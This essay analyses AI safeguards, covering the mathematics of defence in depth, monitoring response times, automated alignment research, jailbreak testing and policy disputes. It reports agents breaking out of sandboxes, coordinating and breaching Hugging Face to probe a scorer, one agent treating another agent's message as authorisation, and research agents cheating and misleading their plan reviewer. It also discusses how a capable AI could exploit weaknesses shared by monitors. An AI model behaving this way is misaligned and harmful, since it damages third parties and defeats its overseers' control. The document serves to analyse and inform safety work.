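OpenAI bases its argument on defence in depth. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), it accepts that it cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm, so it depends more on confinement and monitoring during training.

Suppose that a system has three layers and that each misses 10% of dangerous attempts. If the layers fail independently, the share that gets past all of them is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%. Out of a million attempts, 1,000 succeed. Now suppose that 5% of each layer's failures have a cause that defeats all three layers at once. The rate becomes:

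0.05 × 0.1 + (0.95 × 0.1)³ ≈ 0.59%

About 5,900 attempts in a million now succeed, and 5,000 of those come from the shared cause. The numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured the true ones for a frontier model. The formula is the beta-factor model, which reactor engineers use for backup equipment, and beta is the shared fraction. A nuclear plant may have several emergency generators, but one flood can disable them together, as the tsunami did at Fukushima Daiichi in 2011.

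| Share of failures common to all layers | Successes per million attempts, three layers | Successes per million attempts, four layers |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1,000 | 100 |
| 5% | about 5,900 | about 5,100 |
| 20% | about 20,500 | about 20,000 |
| 50% | about 50,100 | about 50,000 |
| 100% | 100,000 | 100,000 |

A fourth layer stops 90% of the attempts that get past the first three if the layers are independent, but only about 13% if the shared fraction is 5%. Halving the shared fraction would do more than adding a fourth layer, reducing the successes with three layers to about 3,400. Once a company has a few layers, it gains more by making them different from one another than by adding another of the same kind.

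A capable AI facing every layer would probably make the layers more likely to fail together. Unlike a flood, it could look for a weakness that all the safeguards share, or wait until several were weak at the same time. A monitor built from the same kind of model as the agent may also have the same blind spots. OpenAI expects models to do most of its security work soon, so a flaw common to those models could weaken monitoring and containment together.

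The best answer to this is to layer safeguards that fail for different reasons. An agent that persuades a monitor that a command is harmless still cannot reach the internet if it has no connection. OpenAI now believes that responsible frontier training should have no live internet access. An agent would then need to deceive the monitor and get through a separate technical barrier, although a person with the power to open that barrier could still become a shared weakness.

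Stopping an agent after a failed attempt also helps. Let *p* be the chance that one attempt gets past every layer, and *d* the chance that a failed attempt leads the company to stop the agent permanently. If the agent keeps trying until it succeeds or the company stops it, its chance of eventually succeeding is:

*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*) × *d*)

With *p* at 0.59%, the agent eventually succeeds about 1.2% of the time if the company catches half of its failed attempts, and about 10.5% of the time if the company catches one in 20. Detection and a quick response can therefore matter as much as the layers. The formula assumes that, after catching an attempt, the company doesn't restart the same model with the same aims.

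Some of OpenAI's recent work fits this reasoning. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a system that stops a research model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. The models also stop if the system itself fails. Making the decision takes longer, and could take about an hour in a slow case. In August, OpenAI aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitors detecting something, and staff were then expected to pause the job unless they could establish within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm.

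OpenAI's new monitoring would have given people time to stop the July attack on Hugging Face. When OpenAI replayed the recorded activity of the agents responsible, the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after they left the test environment and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face's systems, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. The replay is a lenient test, because OpenAI built the monitoring after studying that attack. In a new incident in September, the system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. But a faster agent could complete an attack before anyone responded. Monitoring is also expensive, adding about 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covers, by OpenAI's estimate.

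### Using AI to do alignment research

Safeguards can improve alongside AI capabilities only if research on them keeps pace, and there are few human alignment researchers. OpenAI and Anthropic hope that AI can do much of this work. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) tested the idea with agents built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. Chen was in Anthropic's fellowship programme and Kirchner works for the company.

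The researchers chose ten failures that others already knew how to measure, including deception, flattery, power seeking and compliance with jailbreaks. For each failure, five agents worked in parallel on a small open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and alter. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method and wrote it up before seeing any results. It then trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip and received a score. The agents could read each other's results and continued for up to 48 hours.

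The score for each test was the share of the possible improvement that the training achieved:

(new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

A model that went from 60% to 80% would have closed half of the gap to 100%. Chen and colleagues combined three to five such tests with a geometric mean, which multiplies the results before taking a root. An agent scored zero overall if its model failed to improve on even one test, so it could not win by training the model to do well on a single test. They also rejected methods that made the model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

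For all ten failures, the best method also improved behaviour on a test the agents had never seen. The improvement held in models up to 4.7 times as large, and mostly held in longer conversations designed to provoke misbehaviour.

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 human researchers, who had worked in AI safety for an average of 2.5 years and had up to eight hours to develop each idea. The ideas covered seven of the ten failures. The best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. The agents cost about $4 an hour to run, and the researchers earned $150 an hour.

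But the agents had a large advantage, because they could revise their methods after seeing the scores and the people could not. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 scored attempts, so luck raised it somewhat. For three of the seven failures, no human idea both improved the model and passed the check on its general abilities, so the agents had little to beat. Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison. They conclude that people could choose what to measure, agents could search for promising methods, and people could then refine those methods.

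In another experiment, closer to what the companies need, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to align an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had not yet had most of Anthropic's alignment training. In about 60 hours it found a method that scored 65% in behavioural audits, compared with 72% for the released model. A weaker AI can therefore improve a stronger one's behaviour, at least when the difference is small and the faults are measurable. The result is more encouraging than those for the chains of oversight in the MIT study, but the experiment did not test a model that hides its faults from the audit.

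Chen and colleagues also found that the agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In most cases the agent resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score, but in eight it tried to mislead the program that reviewed its plans. None of these produced a method that the study reported. Chen and colleagues warn that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection, and that an agent more intent on its score could manipulate the evaluation itself.

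The hardest alignment problems also lack tests like these. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that automated research might fail even if the agents are honest. Some important questions cannot be scored, such as whether a set of experiments really shows that a model is safe. Agents could produce convincing answers containing systematic errors that neither they nor people notice, and a company would be confident in a model it had failed to align. Those errors could also end up in a safety case. Chen and colleagues add that serious faults may appear only in tasks that take days, which makes experiments slow, so alignment could improve more slowly than capability.

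### Changing the design

In a 2025 paper, *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio and his colleagues proposed "Scientist AI", a system that would explain and predict but have no goals of its own. One part would propose theories to explain the available data and assign each a probability. Another would answer questions by combining the theories' predictions. Bengio's non-profit, LawZero, is trying to build the system.

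Such a predictor could serve as a guardrail on an ordinary agent. Suppose an agent tries to run a command on a company's server. The predictor gives a 90% probability to the theory that the command deletes temporary files, which would carry a 0.1% chance of serious harm, and a 10% probability to the theory that it destroys customer records, which would carry a 60% chance. The overall chance of harm is 0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.6, or about 6%. If the company had set the limit at 1%, the guardrail would block the command. An ordinary monitor might accept the more likely explanation and allow the command.

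Bengio hopes that a predictor trained to find the truth would have no incentive to flatter people or side with the agent it checks. It would still need to understand the agent's plans, so the problem of the weaker overseer remains unless the predictor is about as capable as the agent. People would also have to define harm. The design does not prevent misuse either, because a company could turn a very good predictor into an agent by asking it which action would achieve a goal and then taking that action.

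The evidence so far is mostly theoretical. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, a 2024 paper by Bengio and colleagues, derived mathematical bounds on the probability of harm, which a cautious predictor could use to reject actions. It tried the approach in a small simulated gambling problem. The 2025 paper is a research plan, and neither paper tested a complete Scientist AI on a frontier agent.

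LeCun would instead replace the agent itself. His 2022 paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, proposes a system that uses a learned model of the world to predict the results of possible actions, then chooses the actions with the lowest predicted cost. Some costs come from the task, while others act as guardrails, which are fixed in advance and which training cannot change. For example, a robot might reach a table in 10 seconds by passing very close to a child, or in 25 seconds by going round. If passing close to a child adds a cost equal to 100 seconds, the robot goes round. Although people can talk today's models out of refusing, a user could not talk the robot out of that cost.

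The guardrail would work only if the system predicted correctly. If the camera missed a child under a blanket, the system would rate the dangerous route as safe. A powerful planner makes this problem worse because it searches through many plans and tends to find ones whose penalty the world model has underestimated. It is also much easier to define a penalty for hitting someone than for manipulating them or gradually making them dependent. An explicit objective can still be unsafe, as in Bostrom's example of a machine that maximises happiness.

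LeCun's approach has produced working robots, but only for simple tasks. In 2025 his colleagues at Meta presented V-JEPA 2, a world model trained on more than a million hours of video and then on about 62 hours of robot recordings. Robot arms used it to pick up and move objects in laboratories where it had not been trained, planning their movements towards a picture of the desired result. The experiment supports the idea of planning with a world model, but the robots lacked the kind of guardrail objectives LeCun proposes. He has since left Meta and founded a company to develop such systems.

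Bengio's predictor would be easier to adopt than LeCun's design because it could work alongside the agents that companies already sell. LeCun's design would help only if it became good enough to replace those agents. Until then, control depends on the companies' safeguards and on whether the companies follow their own rules.

### Rules that companies can rewrite

Critics say that companies loosen their rules when the rules become burdensome. The clearest example is from February 2026, when Anthropic introduced version 3.0 of its policy and dropped its promise not to continue without adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that under the new version, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the change broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions.

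Anthropic replied that stopping unilaterally would not make the world safer. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that a pause would help nobody if competitors raced ahead. GovAI was cautiously sympathetic, judging it better to be honest about constraints than to keep commitments a company would not follow in practice. It added that the effect would depend on how Anthropic carried out the changes and how other companies reacted.

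Kaplan's argument is reasonable for one company, since a cautious developer that stops may leave AI development to careless ones. But it means that Anthropic's commitment to pause is weakest when the race is closest, which is when every company has the most reason to neglect safety. If all the leading companies reason this way, none of them will stop first.

In August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, at the end of July. OpenAI denied it. TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) quotes a spokesperson as saying, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." The spokesperson added that research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The Financial Times did not withdraw its report, and both accounts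 agree that senior staff in separate fields now hold responsibility for assessing these risks.

Under this arrangement, people who work close to the models may act on a warning that a central team would only file, but it also puts the judgement nearer to those who want to release the product. TNW suggested testing OpenAI on whether it would announce its next pause itself or leave others to discover it. OpenAI passed that test in September, when it announced that it had paused training of its most capable models after one gained limited access to the internet. It also cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had done worse than its predecessor on honesty and on staying within its authority. Training resumed on 1 October with the models cut off from the internet, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*.

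Anthropic has also slowed down. It delayed the initial training of new frontier models by six weeks, a decision it says had nothing to do with safety incidents. These pauses count against the claim that companies will never give up speed for safety. But they lasted only weeks, and the companies chose when to end them. OpenAI says its pause hurt it competitively and that it did not know whether other laboratories were applying comparable standards.

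## The case that the danger is misdescribed

Bengio and OpenAI disagree about how to control a superintelligence, but both think companies may soon be able to build one. Sceptics think this misdescribes the danger, and they make three independent claims. They say that superintelligence will not arrive in the foreseeable future, that AI will spread as slowly as earlier technologies did, giving people time to stay in charge, and that published probabilities of doom are not evidence. Someone could, for example, expect superintelligence within ten years and still think a 10% chance of extinction is a made-up number.

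### Whether superintelligence is in prospect

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon left Anthropic and warned that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who still worked there, put the chance above 10% within ten years. The computer scientist Cal Newport, in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, replied that nobody knows how to build a superintelligence or whether one is possible. He thinks that making language models such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude larger will not be nearly enough, and that many key innovations are missing. The companies expect their models to make these innovations by programming better versions of themselves. Newport calls this a trope, repeated by futurists since the 1960s, that lets people discuss disaster without engaging with technical detail.

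He still wants the government to intervene, because he thinks the pursuit of superintelligence makes companies reckless. He compares OpenAI's part in the Hugging Face attack to putting a fleet of experimental self-driving cars on a motorway and hoping one avoids crashing long enough to win a navigation contest. He expects "more cyber mayhem than catastrophic risk".

In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026), Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, presumes that superintelligence will come eventually. He denies that machines are trying to take over now or will be soon, and says nobody has convincingly shown how a superintelligence with that motive would kill every human. He thinks Yudkowsky and Soares's book is weakest on this point. His objection is strong against predictions of extinction, but people could permanently lose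 control of AI, or die in very large numbers, without humanity going extinct.

Much of the evidence from 2026 counts against Newport's confidence. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, times skilled people on software tasks and estimates the length of task that a model completes in half its attempts. The philosopher Dan Williams (2026) writes in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* that this length has doubled about every seven months since 2019 and every three to four months since 2024. In November a mathematician at Anthropic announced that he and Claude had found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. Williams reports that others have verified the proof.

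Forecasters have often underestimated AI progress. In 2022, a group of forecasters with proven records gave a 2.3% chance that AI would reach a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and it did so in July 2025. Ajeya Cotra describes a similar mistake in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). In January, when the record was about five hours, she predicted that by the end of the year the best model would manage tasks that take people about 24 hours. By early March, METR had estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, although the margin of error ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

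A reader commenting on Newport's essay objected that in early 2026 the best models could not score above 2% on ARC-AGI-3, a test of reasoning without language, but had completely solved it by September. Another reader replied that such benchmarks are "well-containerized knowledge checks" and do not measure raw intelligence. That reply does not explain the Riemann proof well, because there was no earlier proof for a model to memorise.

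The sceptics have better evidence on work that software cannot check. Reinforcement learning suits coding and mathematics because software can check the answers, but software cannot check a choice of research direction in the same way. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements with longer and more open-ended tasks. The models designed new AI evaluations, but METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

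Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares the benchmarks with work inside the companies. Google's data show 80% success only on tasks of about nine minutes, and OpenAI's on tasks of about 16 minutes, after Naam allowed for ambiguous or impossible assignments. Extrapolating from METR's benchmark gives a task length 33 times OpenAI's, a gap of about five doublings. Performance on real work would be 20 months behind the benchmark if it improved at the same rate, doubling every four months. Naam finds that OpenAI's figure grew far more slowly than that between June and October.

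Agents look more capable when judged by a lower standard of reliability. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that by October agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Naam's figures are more reassuring about jobs than about security, because a business handing over a job needs an agent that nearly always succeeds, while an agent that can keep trying to break into a server needs to succeed only once.

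People can also now measure AI self-improvement. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR studied Anthropic from the inside and estimated that its models had been improving at roughly twice their earlier rate since October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI itself probably accounted for most of the acceleration. However, Anthropic redacted some of the key findings, and Naam cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano in which higher spending and other inputs explain much of the change. The doubled pace shows that Newport cannot dismiss the idea of self-improvement as a story from the 1960s, but it does not show a runaway process, which would need each improvement to speed up the next.

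The psychologist Steven Pinker makes a more basic objection, that intelligence is not a single quantity that rises from animals to people to machines. He argues that any system is good at some problems and bad at others, and that it can learn about the world only by observation and experiment. Scott Alexander replies in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense of the word, and that some later model will surpass people. OpenAI's figures support Pinker about unevenness, since its agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models. But an uneven system could be far better than people at the few skills that would make it hard to stop.

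### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University set out a different kind of scepticism in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They see AI as a tool that people can and should keep under control, without drastic laws or technical breakthroughs. They also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so the term does not imply that AI is trivial. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) adds that "normal" means neither mundane nor predictable.

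Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between what a laboratory can demonstrate and what the world uses. Somebody has to turn a new method into a product, and organisations have to adopt it and then change how they work. Each stage can happen only so fast, so Narayanan and Kapoor expect transformative effects to take decades. They also expect people and organisations to keep authority over decisions, and controlling AI to become a growing part of many jobs.

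The journalist Derek Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, accepts the economic part of this argument. US economic growth had been average, unemployment was below 5%, and employment was rising even in jobs that looked easy to automate. He rejects the conclusion about risk because AI models develop dangerous abilities that their developers did not foresee.

Narayanan and Kapoor answered him in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026). They concede that an attacker does not have to wait for slow adoption. Their argument about misuse depends instead on whether attackers or defenders gain more from a new ability, and on what society does to prepare.

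This argument makes guardrails somewhat less important. *At a glance*, Narayanan and Kapoor's guide to their essays, compares making a model that nobody can misuse to making a computer that nobody can use for bad things. If someone asks a model for a polite email telling employees to confirm their bank details, the model cannot distinguish a payroll office from a fraudster, since both could send the same text. The bank that receives an unusual payment order has more information and can stop the theft.

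"Downstream" defences act after the model has given its answer. For computer security, Narayanan and Kapoor want faster repairs, rewards for people who report flaws, and AI-assisted security testing for schools, hospitals and power grids as well as technology companies. Programs that automatically search for flaws have outperformed unaided people for years, and anyone can download them. Defenders gained from these programs because they have deeper access to their own systems than attackers do. A would-be biological attacker needs materials, special equipment and practical skill as well as information, so suppliers can screen orders for synthetic biology products and governments can track dangerous materials.

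Suppose 100 people want an AI model's help with a biological attack. A company's guardrails stop 90 of them, but 60 of those 90 then get the same help from an open-weight model, so 70 people get help in total. If suppliers then refuse half of the dangerous orders, 35 people can continue. The same refusals also stop attackers who never used AI. On this view, guardrails protect people less than OpenAI hopes, so their failure is less disastrous than Bengio fears. *AI security policy*, a policy paper, similarly concludes that guardrails are modestly effective on models that a company hosts, but that sophisticated users can turn to open ones.

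The argument depends on how soon an open model can give the same help. Narayanan and Kapoor put the delay at a few months. Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, agrees that restrictions on the spread of AI will not last, but points out that the underlying problem remains. She would use the delay, which she calls an adaptation buffer, to build defences. Guardrails on the leading models would then be important, but only temporarily.

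Somebody also has to build the defences, and Narayanan and Kapoor admit that the US government has been bad at the ordinary legislation, funding and coordination that their approach requires. They also recall that early internet attacks completely upset the balance between attackers and defenders for a time, when 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines. Far more capable attackers could do much more damage in a similar period.

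Their view is weakest on loss of control. Slow adoption gives little protection inside the AI companies, where the most capable systems run first. OpenAI reports that its median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October, at list prices, 62% more than in September. Slow adoption also would not hold back an agent that escaped from its developer's computers. Human authority could also become a formality, since an executive who approved every AI recommendation would provide very little oversight. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes an interview in which Narayanan seemed to foresee chief executives leaving most of their big decisions to AI.

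### Probabilities, learned tactics and poor security

Narayanan and Kapoor argued in 2024 that probabilities of AI catastrophe are too unreliable to inform policy because they are speculation presented as measurement. An insurer can estimate the risk of a car crash from millions of earlier journeys. Hubinger has no such record to support his estimate of 10%, and neither does anyone who puts the chance at zero, nor Marcus, whose confident title is also a forecast.

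Policymakers do not always need a precise probability. A precaution that would certainly prevent a disaster is worth taking if the disaster's probability exceeds the precaution's cost divided by the loss. Freitas Groff's estimates of the probability of extinction by 2070 ranged from one in 10,000 to one in six. A precaution costing a millionth of the loss would be worthwhile anywhere in that range, but one costing 1% of the loss would be worthwhile only towards the upper end. The sceptics' complaint therefore does most damage to arguments for very expensive measures.

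In November 2026, Breakthrough Journal published an essay that applies similar doubts to the summer's incidents. Its two authors have spent much of their careers separating real environmental risks from apocalyptic ones, and they claim no special knowledge of AI. They explain the Hugging Face attack without assuming that the agents had a will of their own. In their account, cheating that went undetected in training had earned rewards, so the agents learned both to cheat and to cover it up. OpenAI then gave them impossible tasks, a nearly unlimited computing budget and a poorly secured test environment, and deliberately switched off the safeguards used in its commercial products. The agents applied what they had learned, often using methods that human hackers have used for decades.

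The authors see no clear evidence of dangerous misalignment in released models with reasonable safeguards, and they liken the incidents to test flights that push a prototype to its limits. But test flights do not normally endanger bystanders, and Hugging Face had not agreed to take part, so Newport's comparison with cars on a public motorway is closer.

Their explanation of the agents' behaviour is plausible, but it does not make the agents less dangerous. A chess program will take an undefended queen even though it has no wish to win. Likewise, an agent that has learned to get round whatever blocks its task may try to get round a monitor or a command to stop, whether or not it experiences wanting to. Arguments about loss of control require only that an agent be this persistent and sufficiently skilled. The essay accepts that software "need not be autonomous, much less self aware, to do terrible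 damage". Rewarding undetected cheating is also an example of the training problem that worries people who expect guardrails to fail.

The essay also calls the concept of misalignment incoherent, because people apply the word both to a model that follows an instruction to make a bioweapon and to one that hacks a website against instructions. Specifying whose intentions count mostly removes this difficulty. A model that helps make the weapon follows its user's intentions but violates its developer's, while the hacking agent violates the intentions of the people running it. As the essay says, people disagree deeply about which values an AI system should serve, but OpenAI and Hugging Face did not disagree about whether the agents should break in.

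If the problem is poor security, there is more reason for hope, because engineers know how to improve security. But the mistakes are also a warning about guardrails, because one of the richest AI companies made them and more capable agents would be better at exploiting the next ones. ITWeb's *We need AI governance, not superintelligence hype* argues more generally that an unreliable system with access, authority and too little oversight can cause major harm without any ambitions of its own.

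The essay's criticism of extinction scenarios is stronger. A 2025 study by the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, ruled out extinction by nuclear war because the world has too few usable warheads, but said AI might cause extinction by secretly producing enormous quantities of greenhouse gases. The essay asks why an AI able to commandeer so much industry could not make more warheads. It argues for judging safety by plausible catastrophes instead, since a nuclear war that killed hundreds of millions would be unthinkable even if humanity survived it.

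### Who gains from the warnings

Many sceptics add that talk of doom serves the companies. Marcus thinks a decade of it has brought them investment and power. James O'Sullivan (2025), in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, describes a story in which superintelligence is inevitable and only its makers can keep humanity safe from it. Prospect's *We’re all going to die, but not from AI* criticises journalists for treating people in the industry as the experts and ignoring the industry's critics. In *Slippery slop*, Lina Khan, a former chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, objects to what the warnings are used to justify. She writes that Amodei wants an exemption from competition law so that companies can slow down together, and that President Trump has promised "tremendous self-regulation".

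A motive should change how much weight a warning carries. Suppose an observer gives a danger a 10% chance of being real, and a company would warn of it 90% of the time if it were. If the company would also warn 60% of the time when there was no danger, because warnings attract investors, hearing one raises the observer's estimate only to about 14%:

(0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.6) ≈ 0.14

If a disinterested scientist would give a false warning only 10% of the time, the same calculation gives 50%. The company's motive makes its warning weak evidence of danger, but not evidence of safety. The warning would be evidence of safety only if the company were more likely to give it when the danger was not real than when it was.

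The warnings also seem to be sincere. Newport, who has talked to people connected with the companies, believes that futurist convictions drive much of their irresponsible behaviour, and Hinton gave up his job at Google to speak freely. Sincere people can still be wrong, but the sceptics' view is open to a similar suspicion. *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026) suggests that Narayanan and Kapoor's essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true. Whether an agent can break into a server doesn't depend on why people hold either view, and testers can check it.

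Motives matter more when governments decide who should write and enforce the rules, because a company can be right about a danger and still propose a remedy that mainly protects itself. Khan recalls that Meta began introducing its own oversight in about 2018, and that jury trials later revealed the company had concealed evidence of serious harm to children and teenagers.

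## What tests and incidents have shown about guardrails

Several of the best-known AI incidents of 2026 happened during tests in which companies had switched off some safeguards or misconfigured the test environment. These incidents show how AI agents behave with few restrictions, but they don't show how well the guardrails work on products people can buy. Evidence about those products comes mostly from experts who try to get past the safeguards and from the few real attacks that companies have described in detail.

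### Safeguards against misuse

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body founded in 2023, tests frontier models and often gets access to them before release. Its experts look for universal jailbreaks, which get a model to answer a range of forbidden requests. Over several generations of models, the time they needed to find one rose from minutes to several hours, according to Computer Weekly. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two models released six months apart. For certain malicious requests, one took experts ten minutes to jailbreak and the other took nearly seven hours, about 40 times as long. AISI also found vulnerabilities in every system it had tested.

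Experts continued to find flaws in guardrails in 2026. AISI discovered a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within hours, and Amazon researchers found a jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 shortly after its launch, according to CybersecAsia's *New AI jailbreak techniques expose limits of safety defenses*. The US Commerce Department responded to the Fable 5 jailbreak with export controls, which led to a temporary worldwide shutdown of the model. Anthropic brought the model back with an updated classifier, which it claims blocks the attack in more than 99% of cases. Because Anthropic controls access to the model, it could fix it for every customer at once.

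*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), by the research organisation FAR.AI, estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to get reliable help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks from each of four leading models. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol resisted every attack in the test, and FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for either below an estimated $14,000. Attacks succeeded against both Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The costs differed by a factor of more than 100, so if $14,000 is the top of the range, the cheapest jailbreak cost less than $140.

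This is among the best results for OpenAI and Anthropic. All four models were on the market at about the same time, so the large difference between them suggests that a company's effort matters a lot. But $14,000 is a small sum for a government or a large criminal group, and an attacker who finds a universal jailbreak can reuse it until the company notices. Also, FAR.AI could test only attacks that its researchers knew or could invent.

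Real attackers got past Anthropic's safeguards in 2025. In mid-September, the company noticed suspicious activity on Claude Code, its tool for programmers. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), which the company published two months later, attributes the activity with high confidence to a group backed by the Chinese state. The group targeted about 30 organisations in technology, finance, chemical manufacturing and government, and broke into a small number of them. Claude Code did 80–90% of the work, according to SecureWorld's *China-Linked Hackers Used AI to Automate Cyber Espionage Campaign* (2025).

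The attackers were using an ordinary commercial product, so Anthropic had not switched off any of its guardrails. Training failed to make the model refuse, and account monitoring caught the campaign after it had started. Monitoring still let Anthropic cut off the attackers' access to Claude, which it could not have done if they had been running a model on their own computers.

### Models that carry no guardrails

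A company's guardrails apply only to the models that have them. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can retrain it to stop refusing and run it without classifiers, and the developer can't stop them by closing an account. Narayanan and Kapoor estimate that open models catch up with closed ones in a few months, and recent measurements are broadly consistent with this.

In May 2026 the research institute Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The estimate uses an index of general ability, and the average gap on that index was about as large as the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The lag in cyber skills is probably longer. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October finding of a six-to-seven-month lag, with GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, as the leading open model. AISI tested two slightly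 older open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, and found them four to seven months behind. Through most of 2025 AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months.

If a lag of six to seven months holds for GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September, people will be able to download a model with similar cyber skills in March or early April 2027. Astra's guardrails would then have given defenders about half a year of what Toner calls an adaptation buffer. The date is uncertain because the lag was measured on past models and may not apply to the next one, and because an open developer might not publish its best model.

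Attackers recently used AI in separate attacks on the Canadian government, the European Commission and a UK government department, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). Without knowing which models the attackers used, nobody can tell whether they got past a company's guardrails or never encountered any.

### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could exploit software flaws. The agents ran in sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers, and OpenAI had not given them internet access or permission to contact one another. To see what the models could do, it had also left off many of the safeguards that protect its commercial products. Its chain-of-thought monitors, which already covered many training runs, were not running on these tests, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident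 and the road ahead* (2026). Isolation was therefore the main guardrail, and the agents got past it by using previously unknown software flaws.

Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, wrote the independent account, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI reports that the agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took credentials and obtained a limited amount of private data. The agents later gained full administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. The company says the breach did not affect its customer data or the running of its products.

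METR found that the agents seemed to have attacked mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked. They already had a way to produce the answers, but they expected the scorer to reject answers obtained by cheating. OpenAI's scorer didn't check for this, so the attack on another company was unnecessary. The agents' reasoning gives no sign that they were seeking freedom or power for its own sake.

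Impossible tasks were a major cause of this behaviour. Before the incident, 198 of the test's 898 tasks (22%) had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and some of these had no solution. These 198 tasks made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another during the incident. Agents had little reason to look for help with tasks they could solve.

Some agents recognised the attack as unethical and refused to join, which suggests that their alignment training still had an effect with other safeguards off. Many of the 500 or so agents that stayed out had probably finished before the attack began, so they can't all be counted as refusals. Others hesitated and then went ahead. OpenAI describes one agent that had reasoned it should not harm real systems, but continued after another agent told it to go. It treated that message as authorisation, though no person had given any.

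OpenAI also missed chances to prevent the breach. The first unauthorised messages between agents date from 12 May, and later that month an OpenAI team noticed such messages, as well as internet access that was forbidden. The leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not know how significant this was, and testing resumed after repairs. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company failed to act on several warning signs. On 20 July, four days after Hugging Face made the attack public, OpenAI connected it to its own agents.

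OpenAI thinks the safeguards on its products would have made a large difference in stopping the agents. After the incident, it built a test of how often a model attacks the surrounding infrastructure, and found that the instructions and software used in ChatGPT could reduce the rate more than 100-fold. It also found that its automatic reviewer would have flagged many of the dangerous actions. These are the company's own findings, and the METR and Redwood investigation did not cover the effectiveness of safeguards or OpenAI's plan for repairs, according to Greenblatt's (2026) summary.

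A 100-fold reduction is large but may not be enough for a test in which OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents. As an illustration, if 700 out of 20,000 agents would attack without the commercial safeguards, seven would still attack with them. The other agents would be less likely to join in, but according to Greenblatt, hundreds of agents were using one agent's way into Hugging Face within hours. When agents share discoveries, safeguards have to stop nearly all of them or catch the first one quickly.

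### Other containment failures

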